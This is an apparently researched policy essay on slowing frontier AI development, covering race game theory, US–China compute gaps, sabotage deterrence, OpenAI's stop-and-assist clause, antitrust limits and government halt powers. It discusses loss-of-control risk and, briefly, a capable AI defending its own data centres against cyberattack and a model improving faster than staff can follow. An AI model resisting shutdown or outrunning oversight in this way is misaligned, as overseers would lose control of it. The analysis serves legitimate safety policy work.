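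Anthropic loses 42 days of help from the new model. Suppose that model would make research 50% faster than the older ones could by then. The older models would take 42 days to do what the new one would have done in 28, so the company would fall 14 days behind. If the new model would make research only 6% faster, the delay would be about two and a half days. The AI Futures Project's estimate is therefore plausible if Anthropic can make its older models almost as useful for research as the next one would be.

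Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A likely reason is that smaller experiments cannot fully replace a large pretraining run, which improves many abilities at once. If a dangerous ability could only come from the larger model, it would arrive almost six weeks late. Amodei says the smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". He could be right about when the next model will be finished even if Lifland is right about when AI becomes dangerous.

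The 14-day wait could matter more than the six-week delay because it applies to every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That is still only a tenth of the extra year Amodei hoped for in September.

### Setting norms

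A small delay could still be worthwhile if it changes what other companies do. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". When new employees join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

The best example of imitation in 2026 is embedded evaluators, which Altman promised to match within the month, although OpenAI has since agreed to something narrower. The summer pauses are weaker evidence because each company had just had an incident of its own. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the employees' letter but wanted the next one to come before a loss of control.

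Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but thinks Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier pushes its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even the best of those practices woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that the strategy also works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. So Anthropic could slow down further and keep some of its influence.

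### Marketing, or too little to matter

The November measures came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University had already described the company's June call for an option to pause as part of a long-term strategy that also includes defence work and cybersecurity. Anthropic had reason to want a better reputation for safety, because a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days before the shares began trading that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

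The rise in the share price does not show why Amodei delayed the run, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But it suggests they did not expect the delay to cost Anthropic much, so Anthropic's willingness to accept it is little evidence that it would accept a costly one. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is better evidence of sincerity, because it uses staff whom competitors would like to have. OpenAI also took a real loss when it abandoned its training run.

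OpenAI faced commercial pressure too. In September, Altman told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. A company can easily reverse such decisions, just as Anthropic rewrote its pause clause in February.

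Voluntary action can be faster than legislation. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence perhaps in early 2028 if nobody slows down, and thinks that avoiding catastrophe may require aggressive pacing or a pause within six to twelve months. Jurkovic would press the companies to slow down without waiting for government, and would also lobby California for a law or an executive order within that time. A delay of two or three days is far too short on that schedule, but a chief executive could order a much longer one immediately.

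## Why rivals would break a slowdown

A chief executive who orders a long delay is betting that competitors will slow down too, or that falling behind them won't matter much. The bet gets worse as AI comes closer to doing its own research, because a company or country then stands to gain most by breaking a slowdown.

### What a month's lead could be worth

In the earlier example of an explosion without limits, each new generation of a model takes half as long as the one before. Suppose a rival follows the same path one month behind. For the first eleven months, the rival is never more than one generation behind. But when the leader finishes its sixth generation, shortly before the end of the twelfth month, the rival has finished only three. That one-month lead decides the race if the sixth generation is good enough at hacking or weapons design to stop anyone from catching up.

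People disagree about whether a real lead would compound like this. *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, reports that Anthropic and many supporters of strict export controls think the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in computing power before full recursive self-improvement. It contrasts them with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who sees self-improvement as another step in normal development. If Huang is right, a rival that breaks a slowdown would gain little. But a government that thinks he is probably right may still be unwilling to risk its security on that.

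Companies also have money at stake. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors priced those commitments assuming fast progress.

A rival's progress is hard to see, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this delay in a formal model of two competing firms. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a slowdown more attractive. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, finds that delay also raises the risk when firms are honest, because both push further if each learns only later that the other has stopped.

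Suspicion may be enough to start a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their choices depended on early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just on their appetite for risk. Volunteers in a game may not behave like heads of government, but the result is a reason not to rely on cautious leaders alone.

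### A game with two players

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this description fits only if the danger is low.

Suppose two countries each choose to pause or race. A country that wins the race with its AI under control gains 10, and the other loses 10. If the winner loses control of its AI, both lose 90. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If neither races, nothing changes.

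The table shows the average result for two estimates of the chance that the winner loses control.

| | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races: result for the racer | 5 | −10 |
| One races: result for the other | −14 | −26 |
| Both race | −4.5 each | −18 each |

At 5%, if its rival pauses, a country gets 5 by racing and 0 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get −4.5 each, when they would have got 0 each if both had paused.

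At 20%, racing against a paused rival gives −10, so a country that trusts its rival to pause will pause too. If it expects its rival to race, it will still race, because racing then gives −18 and pausing gives −26. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. For an agreement to hold, each country must be convinced that the other is keeping it.

The game changes from one kind to the other when the chance of losing control is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is how many times worse a catastrophe is than winning is good. That threshold is 10% for the *k* of 9 used here, 1% if *k* is 99, and 50% if *k* is 1. The post describes 9 as fairly conservative, but one commenter objects that leaders who expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age may value winning much more.

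Once the danger is high enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, the amount of trust required depends on the danger. If the chance of losing control is 12%, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 81% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 44% when the chance of losing control is 20%, and to 11% when it is 50%. According to the post, fear of losing the race raises the threshold but never turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the penalty for losing the race were 30 instead of 10, a country facing a 20% danger would need to be about 62% sure that its rival would pause.

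The danger also has to be common knowledge. If one country puts the risk at 5%, it will race regardless, and a rival that estimates 20% will then do better by racing too. Even agreement on a high figure may not be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind unacceptable.

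Real countries would choose repeatedly whether to pause or race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which uses a similar two-country game, acknowledges this limit and suggests that in a longer game, pausing would make sense until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the opponent. A successful slowdown could then become more tempting to break, because the next model would look safe enough to make winning the race worthwhile.

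Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can change speed at any time, that safety advances at a steady rate, and that disaster becomes possible whenever the leading AI model gets ahead of safety. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, they can keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them, because each would lose its own future profits in a disaster. Expectations matter most at intermediate levels of risk, where either outcome can sustain itself. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, but firms may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

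### *Racing to the Precipice*

In these games, the danger is the same whoever wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team decide how much danger to accept.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

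A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

A team that slightly reduces its safety precautions is more likely to win the race, and winning matters more to it when enmity between teams is high. Reducing precautions also raises the chance of disaster, but only if that team wins. When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so each gives less weight to the risk it is taking.

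If teams know everyone's abilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, meaning that each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win only by going below 0.3. Winning at that level would be worth about 0.3 to the second team, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut corners. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by overtaking.

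The next table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when *μ* is 1. At this value, the largest possible difference in ability counts as much as giving up all safety.

| | No team knows any abilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
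| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Halving the enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it. But if ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, extra teams can reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

Surprisingly, a race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close is under pressure to be less careful. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, qualifies this result by showing that teams may compete less if they discover they are far apart, though they may cut more corners if they discover they are close. It also finds that races are generally at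 least as dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, which fits the worry about compounding leads.

Armstrong and colleagues' model includes no agreement for inspectors to check, so it isn't an argument against inspections. Once rivals have promised to slow down, secrecy gives a cheat time to build a lead. An inspector who confirmed that a company was keeping to its limits, without revealing how capable its models were, would avoid some of the harm that comes from rivals knowing each other's capabilities.

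### How competition changes the pace

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the AI that wins is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect building AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would suffer from a disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win.

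The effect of limits on computing power also depends on that critical number. More resources per firm always bring AI sooner, but they make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above. With few firms, extra resources may go to safety as well as speed, so a general limit on chips could backfire. A research-compute cap is less open to this objection because it doesn't restrict safety work.

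*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up the takeoff by comparing three racing companies with three that follow a common rule. The rule sets the share of computing power used for research at the level that is best for the companies jointly. Under this rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting research directly, would cut the risk only to 54%.

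These figures only illustrate how competition might work, because Gan started from the same assumed 18 months and 75% as in the single-company model, then set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would choose that speed. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In it, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a company can persuade others to slow down by credibly committing to do so first.

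### A promise that gets harder to keep

Countries can make a slowdown credible by threatening to resume racing if they catch another country cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long this threat would keep two countries in a pause. Both benefit from the lower risk, but either could gain more by secretly advancing. Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

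Monitoring becomes more expensive over time because the growing stock of chips lets a cheat catch up faster, so the other side has to detect cheating sooner. In the main example, cooperation fails 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to about 6.9. If both sides also commit to safety research that the other can verify, cooperation lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start.

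The exact number of months depends on invented values for what each country stands to gain or lose, but the reason for the decline does not. That reason is another argument for limiting chip growth during a long pause. The example also assumes that the lagging country has much less computing power than the leader. With equal computing power, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

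### Can America afford to slow down?

The dispute over China is largely about which advantage to measure. The analyst Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that American models lead China's by six to nine months, which is close to Amodei's estimate. Amodei rejects a pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first, though he supports pacing combined with export controls. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argues from the same rivalry that the United States should accelerate instead.

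The American lead over China is much larger when measured by computing power. Parrack, writing for Forethought in October, estimates it at about nine to one and argues that this makes pacing feasible. American computing power is divided among competing companies, so the leading one has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. That might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. It could therefore match its counterpart's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security.

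Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them in its economy and armed forces. The ratio could be even higher after subtracting the computing power used for research. If China had 1 unit of computing power and the United States had 9, and China and an American company each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

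Parrack adds that pacing may not slow development much in the end, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Pacing would also give American companies time to improve their security, which matters because a lead in algorithms is worth little if China can quickly steal it.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* takes this possibility seriously, arguing that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can get enough chips. Suppose the leading American company has a fifth of its country's computing power, or 1.8 on the same scale. A pooled Chinese project that used half its chips for research would have 0.5. The American company could match that with 28% of its chips, well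 below the 65% in the earlier example, so it could still slow down a good deal. But under a 15% cap it would have only about half as much research compute as the Chinese project. The ninefold advantage leaves room for moderate pacing, but a strict cap might require American companies to pool their chips too.

American export controls might also fail. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Rhodium Group compares the chips installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, and estimates how the gap would change under two policies:

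| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Enforce strict controls | 12× | 17× | 5× |

If the national advantage fell from ninefold to threefold and the leading company's edge shrank in proportion, that company's research would be only about 8% faster than its Chinese counterpart's, leaving it almost no room to slow down. But even under the looser policy, the gap in 2027 is still sevenfold. The objection is therefore much more serious for a slowdown that lasts until 2030 than for one next year. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* similarly forecasts that China's main domestic chipmaker will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028.

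The United States could still lose its lead by accident, perhaps because it misjudged how fast China was moving. Under pacing, American companies would have chips they could switch back to research, and they would still have far more AI systems at work than China. Those advantages should protect the lead if the companies notice in time and progress is gradual. But if a small lead compounds, having nine times as many systems may not make up for China having a much better one.

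The risk from a rival also depends on how the leader slows down. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that if the country behind keeps racing, a waiting period or a monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own AI less dangerous but raises the risk for the world. Both measures delay the leader most near the end of the takeoff. That timing makes a waiting period useful at home, but under either measure it also lets the rival draw level with very capable models of its own. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly.

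### Slowing those who copy

An American slowdown might also slow China. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from through distillation, and worse algorithms and models to steal. In that case, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than calculated above.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a country six months behind the leader takes 12 months to catch up. It uses that assumption, not measurements, to calculate that the country initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. This share falls as the country catches up, because there is less left to copy.

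*America First* (2026) uses Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an example. It concludes that Kimi K3 drew to some extent on American models and that pacing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere. It also credits Chinese laboratories with techniques that American companies have adopted. A Chinese company that depends less on copying American work would slow down less if American companies were paced.

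If American companies slow down but leave their best models poorly guarded, Chinese companies can copy them, close the gap quickly, and then continue on their own. Anthropic wants the United States to disrupt distillation and tighten export controls whether or not it slows its own companies. Both measures would help the United States keep more of its lead during a slowdown, though they might also make China less willing to negotiate.

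### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes restraining states through threats instead of trust. If one state seemed about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme, with physical attacks on its data centres. No state would try to gain dominance this way, because each would expect to be sabotaged. The proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would perish.

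The threat of sabotage could deter racing even if governments do not think AI is very dangerous. In the two-country game, when the chance of losing control is 5%, racing against a paused rival is worth 5. Suppose sabotage would leave the racer with −5, because it would have wasted its money and lost its data centres. If the rival is more than 50% likely to detect the project and stop it, the racer does better to pause.

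Detecting a project in time may be hard, because a software-driven explosion could take place in existing data centres that look the same from outside. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites an objection by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. A state could spread its chips over more sites or bury them, and a sufficiently capable AI might defend its own data centres against cyberattack.

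False alarms are more dangerous. Even a company measuring its own progress can mistake noise for a doubling. A rival state relying on its intelligence agency would have much worse data, and might attack a country that was keeping its promises. The verification tools described earlier could reduce this danger, but a state might refuse to show inspectors the exact locations a rival would most want to attack.

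An attack on a data centre could also start a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing imply that a race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, a rival has a strong reason to use force before the leader finishes. The same assumptions make a threat of sabotage believable and give the target a reason to retaliate or to hide its next project better.

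## Stopping to assist a leading project

A company that is losing the race could stop competing and help the leader instead of sabotaging it. A stop-and-assist clause is a developer's promise to do this once a rival comes close to the goal. OpenAI made such a promise in 2018. Companies and governments could get a similar result by merging their projects before anyone is close.

### What the leader gains

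Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of the second and eight months ahead of the third. If it spends more than two months fixing a safety problem, it loses its lead. If the second company stops competing, the leader can spend up to eight months. It may also get the second company's chips and staff, and could use all of them for safety research.

The leader gains little if the third company is close behind the second. American developers are so close together that most of them would have to join. Chinese companies would then be the nearest competitors. Amodei thinks they trail by six to twelve months, so a purely American merger could provide at most that much time.

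A merger does not slow research by itself. In the earlier comparison with China, the leading American company needed 28% of its chips to match a pooled Chinese project. A merged American project, with five times as many chips, would need less than 6%. But if it put 65% of its chips into research, as the company in the earlier example did, it would have five times the leading company's research compute. Using the same exponents as before, its research would go two to three and a half times as fast as that company's. The merged project would still need a cap or a waiting period to ensure that it used its advantage to slow down.

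### The clause in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

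OpenAI gives no test for whether a project is value-aligned. Elsewhere in the Charter it commits itself to spreading the benefits of AGI widely, avoiding undue concentrations of power and doing safety research, so a rival with the same stated aims might qualify. A company can also be safety-conscious in attitude without being safe. Because the criteria are so loose, OpenAI could just as easily reject a rival, even one that presents itself as unusually careful, as Anthropic does. The word "project" is not limited to companies or to the United States, so a government laboratory or a Chinese developer could in principle qualify.

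OpenAI says a typical condition for assisting another project "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which leaves it free to choose a different condition. It also doesn't make clear whether success means building AGI or building it safely. Several companies could meet the condition at once. If OpenAI put its own chance of success within two years at 60% and Anthropic's at 65%, Anthropic would qualify, but OpenAI might still finish first and could argue that it had no duty to step aside. On the AI Futures Project's timelines, this problem could arise soon.

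OpenAI would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", so it would judge for itself whether a rival qualified. The people making that judgement would have a lot to lose. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the company after its 2025 restructuring, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the original restructuring plan. The foundation appoints the company's directors, but nine of its own 11 directors also sit on the company's board, as *OpenAI Report Card* noted in October 2026. Shareholders can also vote by a two-thirds majority to remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months.

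Two provisions offer some protection against these interests. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its charitable mission, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. But Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's powers are either poorly defined or set out in documents that are not public, so it is hard to know whether they extend to taking the company out of the race.

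OpenAI also does not define assistance, which could mean anything from lending the leader a few safety researchers to handing over all of OpenAI's chips and model weights. If the leader used the extra chips for capability research, AGI would arrive sooner. The clause does not require the leader to slow down in exchange for help, so it is incomplete as a means of pacing unless OpenAI adds that condition in a case-by-case agreement.

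### Whether the promise still stands

The promise survived when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got".

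People disagree about whether the commitment is legally binding. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the restructuring describes it as still binding. Not For Private Gain argues that it would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The attorneys general could probably act if OpenAI dropped the Charter altogether, since adopting it was a condition of their agreement. A rival that sued to demand OpenAI's help would have a much weaker case.

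In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles, *Our principles*, without the clause. Altman (2026) says there only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This overstated the evidence because the clause remained formally in place. Altman did not revoke it, and the Charter on OpenAI's website still included it on 24 June. However, Altman promised in the new principles to be transparent about how and why they change, and did not explain the omission there. The clause's absence from the newer document is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would act on it.

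Anthropic's conditional offer to pause is related, but under it every company would stop and none would have to help another, so Anthropic would keep its models, staff and competitive position. The safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI concern each company's own models.

### Pacts, mergers and shared laboratories

Companies could cooperate without anyone leaving the race, or they could go further and combine everything. The table compares three possible arrangements.

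| | Safety pact among companies | Merged national project | Shared international laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Stay with their employers, though some may test rivals' models | Work for one organisation | Come from all the member countries |
| Chips | Each company keeps its own, perhaps under a common cap | The project pools them | Members contribute some and accept limits on the rest |
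| Model weights | Each company keeps its own secret | The project holds them all | Members share control of them |
| Investors | Keep their shares but may wait longer for returns | Accept a buyout or shares in the project | Governments compensate them, or they keep businesses that sell existing models |
| Control | Each company's board, within the terms of the pact | One board, probably with a large role for government | A council of governments |

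A pact is the easiest option to arrange, but even modest pacts can fail. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal got as far as contracts and then collapsed. Companies that cannot complete a deal to test models will find it even harder to agree on how fast to build them.

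A merger removes rivalry inside a country, but someone has to pay for the merger. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and the merged project would inherit its huge computing agreements and still owe the money if it slowed down. OpenAI's partners also have claims on its technology. Microsoft's contract used to end its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, but Willison writes that this provision appeared to end in April 2026. A project that took over OpenAI's models might therefore have to bargain with Microsoft too.

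An international laboratory would be the only one of the three to include rival states. European governments already run CERN, their particle physics laboratory, in a similar way. But CERN's members have no competing accelerators that could give one of them military dominance. An AI laboratory would slow the race only if its members also limited their own projects. Otherwise it would be another competitor, and every member's spies could try to steal its model weights from inside.

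### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central part of American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a joint pause this way.

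Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause similar models until someone has fixed the problem. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The commitments, notices and penalties that make a pause reliable are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

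Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the potential catastrophes would mostly harm people who are not party to any sale. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

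*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers filed an antitrust lawsuit on 18 September 2026 accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who had confirmed that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver from competition law, and the plaintiffs use this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

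Lehane does not expect OpenAI to need a waiver and compares the talks to airlines sharing safety information (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). The comparison works for warnings about a dangerous flaw, but it is much weaker for an agreement to build less, because airlines that share accident data still compete over how many flights to offer.

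The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue new guidance on when a pause deserves a full weighing of benefits and harms. This would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, but an exemption passed by Congress could. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would exempt agreements made exclusively to reduce certain AI security risks, including hidden code that compromises a model and attempts to copy a model's abilities. A pause to give alignment researchers more time would probably not qualify.

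FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, because both could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, calls the idea "a cartel by another name". A law requiring every leading developer to stop at a stated threshold would avoid most of this problem, because the government would set the terms and companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring.

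Stop-and-assist raises its own antitrust problem. A company may leave a market on its own, but if it agrees with the leader to do so, the two are agreeing to stop competing. A full merger leaves a single company, which can't conspire with itself, but the Clayton Act lets the government block mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

### One project instead of several

With only one project, customers and worried employees would have no rival to turn to. OpenAI argued in November that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Its Charter commits it to avoiding undue concentration, and helping a rival gain an unchallenged lead could conflict with that commitment. But an unchecked race might also end with one winner, so a monopoly with rules written in advance should be compared with an unplanned one. A merger is easier to defend if the deal includes, from the start, outside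 evaluators and limits on how the project uses its models.

Critics also worry about relying on one organisation to get everything right. A break-in at a single project could expose the best work of the whole industry, and no competitor would be testing the project's assumptions, though separate teams within it could partly make up for this by trying to break each other's models. However, having more projects creates more chances for one to lose control of its AI. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41%. A single project would have to be about four times as dangerous as each of the five to match that.

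The effect on other states is harder to contain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao already compares the AI race to the Manhattan Project. If the United States merged its AI companies, China would have good reason to see the merger as a military programme and pool its own chips in response. Limiting the merged project's research would make that reaction less likely, but only if China could verify the limit.

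Companies may also disagree about who is ahead. Different measures can rank models differently, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3, and companies keep their newest models private.

Suppose success is worth 100 in total. If two companies race, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so together they can expect 70. If they merge, the chance of disaster falls to 5% and they can expect 95. If both think the leader has an 80% chance of winning the race if there is no disaster, the leader expects 56 from racing and the other expects 14, so many ways of splitting 95 would leave both better off. But if the second company thinks its own chance is 60%, it expects 42 from racing. The two would then want at least 98 between them, so no split of 95 would satisfy both.

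They could avoid this by agreeing on shares years earlier, before either knows who will lead, but their lawyers might advise them not to discuss such an agreement because of current competition law.

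## Government power to order a halt

A government order would avoid the antitrust risk and bind even a company that had refused to sign a pact. But officials can order only what the law allows, and Congress designed most of the American powers that work within days to control exports, impose sanctions or direct factories in wartime.

Federal officials could learn that a developer's unreleased model is improving its successors faster than the staff can follow. They might then want the company to stop using the model for research, and to stop training the next one, within days. Blocking the model's release would not help, because nobody outside the company has it.

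### What existing American law reaches

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that a robust system for tracking and licensing such models would almost certainly need new legislation. Among existing laws, they considered export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Defense Production Act particularly promising. The government could also go to court. The table shows what each option could stop.

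| Power | Release | Internal use | Training | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Access by foreigners, which in practice can mean everyone | Use by foreign employees | Little, apart from foreign employees' access | Exports, but not chips already in American data centres |
| Emergency economic powers | Dealings with foreign customers | Little | Little | Deals that involve a foreign interest |
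| Defense Production Act | No clear power to block it | Can require reports, with no clear power to stop it | Can require reports, and might delay it by giving other work priority | Might allocate them to defence work |
| Court order | Conduct that breaks a law | The same | The same | The same |

Export controls are the government's fastest tool. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which, according to Lawfare, imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, but American staff who use a model on chips in an American data centre are not exporting anything.

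The emergency economic powers have a similar gap. After declaring a national emergency, the president can block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, but the threat must come largely from abroad. The president might be able to stop a developer from renting computing power overseas, but could block very little if an American company's model were improving itself inside the United States.

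The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Congress designed its main powers for steel mills and tank factories, and according to Lawfare they fit AI awkwardly. President Biden used the act to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The act's best use in the first few days is probably still to get information.

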